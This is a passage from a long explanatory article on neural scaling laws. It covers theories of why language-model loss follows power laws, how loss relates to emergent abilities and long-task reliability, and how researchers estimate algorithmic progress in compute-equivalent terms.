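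They then looked for such patterns in the Pythia models, a public family of language models trained on the same text. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those whose losses would respond similarly to changes in the parameters. Many groups made sense, such as one whose tokens all continued a numerical sequence. The Pythia models' size exponent of 0.083 implies that group sizes should fall with rank as $k^{-1.08}$, and the measured exponent was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is consistent with the prediction, but it is equally consistent with the exponent of about −1.35 that a size exponent like Chinchilla's would imply.

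The relation between the two exponents is a sharper test, and the model does worse on it. A size exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, while the original Chinchilla fit gives 0.28 and the refit gives 0.37. Kaplan's size exponent implies a data exponent of 0.071, but Kaplan's team measured 0.095. Sharma and Kaplan had already noted that data exponents are slightly larger than size exponents in almost all published studies, whereas this model predicts they should be smaller. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also found that the model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. In that paper's alternative, networks learn skills one after another, each taking about as long as the last, which makes the two exponents equal.

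Other assumptions also look too simple. Michaud and colleagues saw the loss on most tokens fall at several model sizes instead of dropping once, so a typical token would have to depend on many patterns. Their model also treats size and data as separate limits on how many patterns a network learns, although larger networks learn more from the same text. *Skaling* traces the Chinchilla formula's errors to a similar assumption of independence.

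### Inheriting a power law from the data

A related theory drops the idea of discrete patterns. Any dataset of numerical vectors varies more in some directions than in others. Its spectrum lists the amount of variation in each direction, largest first. In natural data, the spectrum often falls as a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) found this shape both in small photographs and in Wikipedia text converted to vectors with GPT-2's embeddings.

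They then analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly. Its first layer produces features using random parameters that never change, and training adjusts only the output. The number of features or the number of training examples, whichever is smaller, determines how many directions of the data the network can use, and the loss comes from the directions it misses. Adding up their contributions gives the same kind of sum as in the table above, so the loss again falls as a power law with exponent $\alpha$. The first layer must be nonlinear to extend the power law to new directions, because a linear layer only recombines those already present. Maloney and colleagues summarise the result as "power-law in, power-law out", and they found no scaling law when the data had no structure.

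In this model the exponents for size and data are equal, so it is best to increase both at the same rate, as Chinchilla's developers found. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) solves a version closer to language, in which a network of limited width predicts each token from the one before it and token frequencies follow a power law. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on two real text collections.

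The weakness of this approach is that it keeps features fixed, while real language models learn them during training, which is a large part of why they work. Maloney and colleagues suspected that feature learning is not essential to scaling laws, since their model shows the right behaviour without it. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues disagree and think that theories with fixed features offer limited guidance for modern models.

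### Storing more concepts than there are dimensions

A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Widths of a few thousand are common, but a vocabulary alone has tens of thousands of tokens, and there are many more concepts than that. Networks fit in more concepts than their width by giving each concept a direction in the space and letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

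In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how the overlap affects the loss. They trained small networks to compress a list of 1,000 or more features into $m$ numbers and then rebuild the list. They used a training setting to control how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the networks stored the most frequent features and ignored the rest. In this case, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the theory of rare patterns.

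With strong overlap, the networks stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between features. When a great many directions share $m$ dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is at least about $1/\sqrt{m}$. The loss depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls as $1/m$. This scaling held for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu and colleagues found signs of strong overlap in four families of open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models. Both are close to the predicted 1. This evidence is suggestive, but the wider models in these families are also deeper, so width may not explain the whole drop in loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that the team measured overlap only in the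 output layer, which does not identify the mechanism in the rest of the network. It recommends testing whether interference can predict how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature frequencies.

### Computing the exponent from the text

The theories so far mostly explain why the loss follows a power law, but take the exponent from a fit to data. Linguistics offers a way to derive the exponent instead, because text itself follows several power laws. Zipf's law says that the $k$-th most common word appears about $1/k$ as often as the most common one. Heaps' law says that the number of distinct words grows as a power of the text's length. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects these laws to the loss of language models through Hilberg's hypothesis, which describes how text becomes more predictable with longer context.

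Cagnetta and colleagues used a version of that hypothesis to calculate the data exponent. Their argument has four steps:

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, as $n^{-\beta}$.
2. In a training set of $D$ tokens, chance fluctuations in the counts are about $D^{-1/2}$. Any link weaker than this is lost in the noise, so a model can use context only up to a distance of about $D^{1/(2\beta)}$.
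3. Knowing the previous $n$ tokens reduces the uncertainty about the next one towards its minimum, and the remaining excess falls as $n^{-\gamma}$.
4. Putting the usable distance into step 3 gives a reducible loss that falls as

$$D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, they measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. With ten times as much text, the usable context becomes 3.7 times as long and the reducible loss falls by 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. They trained models from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the loss curves were consistent with these predictions. The curves for different context lengths also collapsed onto a single curve when they were rescaled as the theory requires, which would be unlikely to happen by chance.

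This is the most direct link yet between a property of text and a scaling exponent. Measuring $\gamma$ requires a trained model, because nobody can count long contexts directly, but several different architectures gave consistent values. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is statistically detectable, and it covers only the case where the amount of training text limits performance. In the experiments, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism applies to models trained on trillions of tokens, with contexts of 100,000 or more.

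### Power laws that the data do not contain

Some recent results suggest that the data may not need power-law structure for the loss to fall as a power law. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained language-model networks on random walks, which are sequences of hops between connected points in a graph. The loss followed scaling laws even when the correlations in the sequences had no power-law structure.

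Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that the exponents of present-day language models are fixed by the way the networks work, with the data affecting only the constants in front. They combine three mechanisms:

- **Training time.** The last step of the network, called softmax, converts scores into probabilities. As a prediction approaches certainty, the signal that drives further training fades, and the loss falls as the training time to the power −1/3.
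- **Width.** Interference from superposition falls as 1 over the width.
- **Depth.** Successive layers make similar small corrections, so their errors average out, and the loss falls as 1 over the number of layers.

The number of parameters, $N$, is roughly proportional to the width squared times the depth. If width and depth grow together, $N$ grows as the cube of either, and the loss falls as $N^{-1/3}$. When a model sees each piece of text once, more text means more training steps, so the loss also falls as $D^{-1/3}$, where $D$ is the amount of text. With compute, $C$, split evenly between parameters and text, the reducible loss falls as $C^{-1/6}$, so using a hundred times the compute reduces it to 46% of its original value. This is close to the halving in the worked example based on Chinchilla's formula.

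Liu and Gore's formula, with its exponents held fixed, fitted the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families well. That is weaker support than it sounds, because quite different constants can fit the same training runs almost equally well, and Liu and Gore left out the Chinchilla runs with the least training. But they did not choose the one-third exponent to match the data. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* looked for the proposed mechanism inside language models and found part of it. The scores grew during training with an exponent close to one third in some attention heads, the components that weight earlier tokens, but not in the output layer, where softmax produces the final probabilities.

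### Which measurements favour which theory

The theories use different mathematics, but in most of them extra resources capture ever smaller contributions to the loss, and the power law describes the sum of what is left. Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives two of the theories from one model of data, based on percolation theory, which describes how randomly linked points join into clusters. In one regime, the data break up into subtasks whose sizes follow a power law, as the theory of rare patterns requires. In another, how finely a network can approximate the data limits its performance, as in the theory that places data on a smooth surface.

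Their predictions for the two exponents differ:

| Theory or measurement | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth surface of dimension $d$ | $4/d$ | $4/d$ |
| Rare patterns, frequency $k^{-(1+a)}$ | $a$ | $a/(1+a)$ |
| Random features, spectrum $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| Statistics of text | – | $\gamma/(2\beta)$ |
| Fixed by the network | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.28 |
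| Chinchilla, refit | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Chinchilla's results fit theories with equal exponents, and both exponents are close to one third. Experiments that vary the text suggest that the exponents depend on the data. Cagnetta's team found data exponents near 0.19 for simple stories and 0.14 for Wikipedia, well below one third. Barkeshli and colleagues found that exponents changed steadily as they replaced natural language with simpler and simpler imitations, although their experiments with random walks show that the loss can fall as a power law without a power law in the data. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Cagnetta's models were limited by the amount of text, while Liu and Gore describe models trained on a continuous supply of new text and limited by the number of training steps. An experiment that varied both the text and the number of passes through it would help to settle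 the question.

No theory has yet correctly predicted a frontier model's exponent from first principles. Liu and Gore offer numbers that should apply to such a model, and Cagnetta and colleagues offer a method, but both have checked their predictions only on much smaller or older models. Outsiders also have little data to check predictions against, because they can't work out an exponent from OpenAI's plot of losses against dates.

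### How each power law would end

On a smooth surface, the law continues until the loss reaches the floor. Doubling the resolution cuts the reducible loss sixteenfold but takes $2^d$ times the parameters, or about 4,000 times if $d$ is 12. A high dimension therefore slows progress but also prolongs it. In their teacher–student experiments, Sharma and Kaplan found that the size at which scaling ended grew exponentially with $d$. They also suggest that the surface could be shaped like a pancake, with extra dimensions too thin for today's networks to resolve. Once networks began to resolve them, the exponent would shrink and progress would slow.

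If the loss falls because models learn ever rarer patterns, it will stop falling if the patterns run out. With only $K$ patterns, the reducible loss is proportional to $n^{-a} - K^{-a}$. The subtracted term is constant, so a curve fitted early on would absorb it into the estimated floor and wouldn't show that the list was finite. The loss would follow the fitted curve until the last pattern was learned, then stop slightly above the predicted floor. Heaps' law is mild evidence against a short list, since new words keep turning up as a text grows, though words are only a crude stand-in for patterns. Progress may stop earlier because of expense. In the worked example, the millionth pattern occurs once in 2.6 billion tokens, and a developer may well decide that learning it isn't worth the money.

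In the random-features model, if the data contain no noise, the loss drops abruptly to zero once both the network and the training set are larger than the number of directions. With noise, the loss starts to fall as $1/D$ at that point. Language models' exponents are well below 1, so Maloney and colleagues calculate that the models' loss would fall faster past this point. They do not know how many directions natural text has.

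Interference between concepts keeps shrinking however wide the model gets, but doubling the width at a fixed depth takes four times the parameters. Liu and colleagues think scaling by width is approaching its limits because it is inefficient. They note that open models between 70 and 700 billion parameters have mostly grown deeper instead, and suggest that training methods that encourage superposition could let smaller models match larger ones.

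If the usable context sets the loss, progress should slow when that context reaches the longest passage the model can process. Developers can then lengthen the passages. A different architecture might also change the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues report that on some artificial, hierarchically structured data, convolutional networks, which apply the same parameters at every position, learn from less data than their theory allows. If an architecture has a similar advantage on language, its loss would fall more steeply.

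## Why do better predictions of text turn into new abilities?

Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but people use language models to get translations, working programs and correct answers. A lower loss matters to them only if it brings those abilities. There is a good argument that it should, at least eventually, but it is much harder to say at what loss each ability will appear.

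### Predicting the last line of a proof

Much of any text follows from habit. After "thank you very", a model needs no idea of gratitude to expect "much". Other tokens are hard to predict without working something out. Imagine a short proof about the last digit of $7^{2026}$. The writer shows that the powers of 7 end in 7, 9, 3 and 1, in that order, and then repeat. The writer adds that $2026 = 4 \times 506 + 2$ and concludes "so the last digit is", and the next token is 9. Four imaginary models might predict that token as follows:

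| What the model has picked up | Probability of "9" | Loss on this token |
|---|---|---|
| A digit comes next | 1/10 | 2.30 |
| Powers of an odd number are odd | 1/5 | 1.61 |
| The digit is one of the four in the cycle | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| A remainder of 2 means the second digit in the cycle | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Gradient descent favours the fourth model over the third because the fourth has the lower loss, even though nobody programmed it to favour proofs. Once a network has learned the easy patterns, more of the loss it can still remove comes from tokens like this one, and a reliable way to remove it is to develop internal machinery that follows the argument. Predicting the moves in a chess game record likewise requires keeping track of the pieces, and predicting what a program will print requires working out what the program does. People wrote the text while reasoning about a world, so a model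 that predicts the text better has to represent more of that reasoning and that world. According to The Decoder, Pachocki told *Nature* that pretraining builds a "world model", a kind of internal map of reality.

A model writes by drawing tokens from its own predictions, so no extra step is needed to turn prediction into an ability. If it can finish a proof in a textbook, it can finish a similar proof for a user.

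A network could also lower its loss by memorising answers, and networks do memorise a good deal. But there are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another. Learning to multiply would take far fewer parameters than storing every product, and the network could then also handle products missing from its training text. This is how prediction is linked to compression in practice, since a method is usually much shorter than a list of its results.

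The argument is strongest for a perfect predictor, which would need every ability that the text depends on. Real models are imperfect, and we can't infer from the argument the order in which they acquire abilities. Training only on prediction also rewards the likely answer over the correct one when the two differ. For example, some proofs on the web are wrong, and the best prediction of a careless writer's last line may be a mistake.

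### What an average can hide

The loss is an average over all tokens, and very few tokens resemble the last line of a proof. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on following an argument of this kind, and a model goes from the third row of the table to the fourth on all of them. The model has gained a valuable ability, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0014. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount. Even a forecast accurate to 0.2% could be off by 0.004 when the loss is 2, which is about three times the drop from the new ability.

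A high loss doesn't prove that a model is weak, either. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a token that occurs in the text, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

In practice, loss and ability are more closely related than these examples suggest, as long as the models learned from the same text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text from the same collection, with the same tokenizer and architecture. Models with the same loss performed equally well on a variety of tasks. A small model trained on more text can therefore end up with much the same abilities as a large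 one trained on less.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested what can change the relation between a model's loss on one text and its loss on other texts and tasks. Model size, training settings and the tokenizer had limited influence. So did the architecture, even between transformers, the standard type of network for language, and a rather different design called Mamba. The choice of training data determined the relation. One plausible reason is that models given the same text learn its patterns in roughly the same order, so models with equal loss have learned roughly the same patterns.

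Comparisons between models trained on different data are much less reliable. Researchers have to measure every model's loss on the same text, and their conclusion can depend on which text they choose. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test that asks conversational questions about a passage. When they measured loss on text from C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss and so seemed better. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed better, even though the test scores had not changed.

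### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that some abilities do not improve gradually along with the loss. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from the results of smaller models, and further scaling might produce more such abilities.

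Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* According to *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), they claim that abilities seem to emerge only when measured with nonlinear or discontinuous metrics. A common metric of this kind is exact match, which gives credit only if every token of the answer is right.

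The effect is easy to calculate. If the correct answer has $n$ tokens and the model's average loss on them is $L$, the chance that the model writes exactly that answer is

$$P(\text{exact match}) = e^{-nL}$$

Suppose $L$ starts at 0.69, so that the typical token has a probability of one half, and that each hundredfold increase in compute halves it, as in the worked example for Chinchilla's reducible loss. Halving $L$ takes the square root of the success rate:

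| Compute | Loss on the answer | Typical probability per token | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
| 100× | 0.35 | 71% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 10,000× | 0.17 | 84% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000× | 0.09 | 92% | 42% | 7% |
| 100,000,000× | 0.04 | 96% | 65% | 27% |

The probability per token rises steadily and starts to level off, while the score on 30-token answers stays near zero through a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 such questions, the first three models would probably all score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly. A researcher who had recorded the probabilities of the correct answers would have seen progress all along.

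So harsh scoring surely produced some of the reported jumps, but it may not explain all of them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* gives a counterexample using an artificial retrieval task with adjustable difficulty. At any given difficulty, a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve the task, whatever metric is used. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that gentler metrics smooth out some jumps but leave others. For example, networks of the same size that start from different random parameters may split into those that have an ability and those that lack it. The average over many networks can then rise gradually even though no single network improves gradually.

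Du and colleagues also found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a particular threshold, whether or not the metric is continuous. They proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size, since a small model can have them if its loss is low enough. Researchers can still find such a threshold only by training a model that crosses it, because the scores of models with higher loss don't show where it is.

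These findings fit the theory that models learn ever rarer patterns, each fairly abruptly. An all-or-nothing metric is also the right one for many purposes, since a program with one wrong character may not run and a proof with one false step is invalid. If Schaeffer's team is right about a task, users still see a real jump in performance, but a developer could have forecast it from the model's underlying probabilities.

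### How well can anyone forecast a test score?

Researchers have tried to extend scaling laws to "downstream" tasks, the tests and applications that come after pretraining. Their early attempts went straight from parameters, data or compute to a score, and the results were noisy. Later ones usually go through the loss. In one common version, the score $y$ depends on the loss $x$ as

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

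with constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ fitted to small models. If the formula holds, a developer can predict the loss of a large model from a scaling law and convert it into a score before training begins.

Lourie and colleagues checked how often the formula holds, using results that Samir Gadre and colleagues had collected in 2024 for 46 tasks. Scores followed it on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores varied erratically, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse as the loss improved, or stayed low and then rose sharply. Many of these tasks were well-known tests.

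Research teams can also find different patterns on the same test. On a multiple-choice test called CommonsenseQA, scores in Gadre's results moved up and down as the loss fell, but in a second project they followed a clean curve. The two teams used different network designs and phrased the questions differently, and one changed the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's scores instead showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues dropped another test from their analysis because one version of the testing software had the wrong answer key.

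Some of this disorder reflects poor measurement, which better methods could fix, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge. The second project's largest model had only a billion parameters, and a test that is too hard for every model in a study will show no trend, even if larger models might improve on it. But a developer planning a large run can't tell in advance whether results on a particular test will follow a predictable trend.

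*Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 paper with the same first author, largely gives up on forecasting the scores of individual tests. It points out that such a forecast includes every error in the scaling law for loss, plus errors from later training stages and from the tests themselves. Errors in the scaling law can be severe. In the paper's own small models, the law was invisible when the team tried 4 combinations of training settings per model size, and accurate only with 256. The paper recommends holding the data fixed, choosing whichever design reaches the lowest loss, and trusting that better abilities will follow. That helps a laboratory choose between two designs, but it doesn't predict what the chosen model will be able to do.

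Averages over many tests follow steadier trends than scores on single tests. Ivanov fitted a linear formula to the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models (models with published parameters, trained to reason at length before answering) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The formula used only the base model's loss and the release date, and it accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. Because Ivanov fitted it to those same 19 models, the result does not yet show that the formula can predict the scores of other models.

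The release date matters because the training that follows pretraining keeps improving, so newer models score higher at the same loss. For instance, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

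### How small errors add up over long tasks

Exact match punishes errors within one answer. The same arithmetic applies to jobs with many steps, such as fixing a fault in a large program or booking a trip, and there it can make a very small improvement extremely valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a model that gets each step right with probability $p$. If a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. The longest task that the model can complete with probability $s$ then has

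$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a few values of $p$ this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it handle tasks ten times as long, because that length depends on the error rate, which has fallen by nine tenths. On a chart of single-step accuracy, the same improvement looks like a plateau because it adds less than one percentage point.

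Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". On this pessimistic reading, errors accumulate until any long task fails. Sinha and colleagues point out that, by the same formula, small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the length of software task that leading models complete half the time had been doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, halving the error rate per step is enough to produce each doubling. Accuracy per step would rise from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%, while the number of steps rose from 69 to 138 to 277.

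All of this assumes that every step is equally reliable, whatever happened before it, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately simple task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

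Nearly all of the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Part of the gap arises because the first turn is easier than the others: the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number. In separate tests, the models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding them, but less reliable at keeping a running total. Larger models lasted for many more turns, with no sign of diminishing returns across the three or four sizes in each family.

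Accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team altered the model's record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. At turn 100, models given a record full of errors made more errors than models given a clean one. Very large models with a clean record were still almost perfect after 100 turns, but they too made more errors when the record was bad. Sinha and colleagues suggest that pretraining causes this behaviour. A transcript with many wrong answers probably continues with more wrong answers, so the model predicts more of them, much as it would predict a slip at the end of a careless writer's proof.

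Errors are therefore not independent. Under the strict rule, this doesn't change the success rate, because a model's mistakes can only affect what it does afterwards, and the first mistake has already failed the task. It matters in tasks where the model could otherwise have recovered from a mistake, which includes most real work. Sinha and colleagues examined published records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks, and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). They caution that such judgements are subjective.

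Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or they may have benefited from not seeing their earlier reasoning. Hiding older turns also helped ordinary models. Telling models to check their work had mixed results, because checking used up space and introduced new mistakes.

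The second assumption, that models never correct themselves, makes the formula underestimate how often they succeed. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps end up wrong, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Models have many chances to correct errors in tasks with quick feedback, such as programming with automatic tests.

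Reasoning also lets a model carry out more steps in a single reply. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the total of a list of words at once, none of the models could handle more than six without reasoning. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120 steps with 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet could do 432, and GPT-5 could do 2,176. If the steps were independent, Gemini would be about 99.8% accurate per step and GPT-5 about 99.99%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for GPT-5 completing eighteen times as many steps.

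Adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, which has no fixed list of steps and often allows more than one good plan. The formula also gives no reason to expect further gains if the error rate stops falling. But it means that a flat score on a short test is poor evidence that useful ability has stopped growing.

### What OpenAI's models could do at each loss

Pachocki gives a rough account of which abilities OpenAI's models had at different levels of loss, which the company measured on a held-out sample of its own code. Assuming natural logarithms, the levels translate into typical probabilities for the correct token as follows:

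| Loss | Typical probability | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | Step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major gains in mathematics and computer security |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematical problems |

The loss falls by only 0.23 from top to bottom, and Cotra and Denain show that most of the fall came after early 2026. But the fall applies to every token, so the correct text becomes about ten times as probable over a passage of ten tokens, and about a hundred times as probable over twenty. A model that seems only slightly better at guessing the next token can therefore be far more likely to get a whole line of code right.

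These levels can't be treated as thresholds that every model must cross. Du's thresholds came from models that shared their training data, tokenizer and architecture, while OpenAI changed how it built its models over the years. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the figures may not be corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Later training also contributed to the abilities in the table, particularly step-by-step reasoning. Measuring loss on code is probably less of a problem, since Ivanov got much the same results for the open-weight models with code, web pages and other kinds of text.

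The people who train these models don't know in advance which abilities they will have. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and become harder to interpret as the models become more capable. When OpenAI published its losses, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He offered no evidence, but the poor record of downstream forecasts makes the claim plausible. A developer can extend the curve to a loss of 0.70 and estimate when a model will reach it, but has no comparable way to predict which abilities belong in the next row of the table.

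## How much of the progress comes from size, and how much from better methods and data?

A scaling law predicts how much a model will improve with more compute if the methods and data stay the same, but developers change these with almost every model. They find better network designs, better ways of adjusting the parameters and better text to train on. A new model is usually both larger and better made than the one it replaces, so a chart of steady improvement doesn't show how much came from size. The split matters because the two sources of progress could run out at different times. A shortage of chips would stop models from growing, but methods might still improve.

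### Measuring methods in units of compute

Researchers compare size and methods by estimating how much compute a better method saves. If an old method needs $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a given loss and a new one needs $10^{24}$, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by all such gains since a reference date. A developer who uses ten times the compute and a method three times as efficient has raised effective compute thirtyfold.

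Hardly anyone can directly observe the gain from better methods and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate it as the improvement left over after accounting for growth in training compute. Economists estimate productivity in the same way, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not account for. Such estimates also include the effects of whatever the formula omits or gets wrong.

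Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the leftover from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They used each model's loss on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. Starting from Chinchilla's formula, they let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

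Here $Y$ is the year of publication, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and the fit determines the growth rates $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the gain in effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates.

By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the central figure, recipes became about 2.7 times as efficient each year. Because the gains compound, the interval implies a ten-year improvement of anywhere from about 340-fold to about 100-million-fold.

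Ho and colleagues extrapolated that better methods increased effective compute about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, which is 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. They also compared pairs of models using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could have been made. Scale accounted for 59% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a better one from 2016, and for 95% of the improvement from an early transformer to GPT-2. Across their comparisons, they credit scale with 60–95% of the gains and methods with 5–40%.

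Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no two models in their data actually differ in efficiency by a factor of 22,000. Developers also tended to adopt new methods and larger budgets at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate with any statistical fit. The fit also cannot separate gains due to better text from gains due to methods that make better use of text.

### Undoing the innovations one at a time

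Experiments can avoid some of these problems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, replaced individual components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The components included the learning-rate schedule, the way the network encodes each token's position, and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

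The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gives a total of 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, tokenizers and better data raised the total to about 76-fold, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. An LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with the size of the run.

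This happens whenever two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose the reducible loss is $aC^{-p}$ for the old design and $bC^{-q}$ for the new one. To find the compute-equivalent gain $f$, set the new design's loss at compute $C/f$ equal to the old design's loss at compute $C$. The result is

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1-p/q}$$

The gain is the same at every scale if the two designs have equal exponents, but it keeps growing with compute if the new design has the larger exponent. Gundlach's figures imply that the transformer's gain over the LSTM slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

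Extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the gains were:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× |
| Kaplan's split of the budget to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Everything else tested, plus mixtures of experts | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. Chinchilla's correction depends on scale because Kaplan's advice was nearly right for small models but became more wasteful as compute budgets grew.

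The extrapolation is very long because the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the multiples are sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, and that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only about 7 times, with an interval of 3 to 46, using a formula that assumes a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. The finding that the transformer's advantage widens with compute is more secure than the figure of 352.

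### A gain that belongs to both

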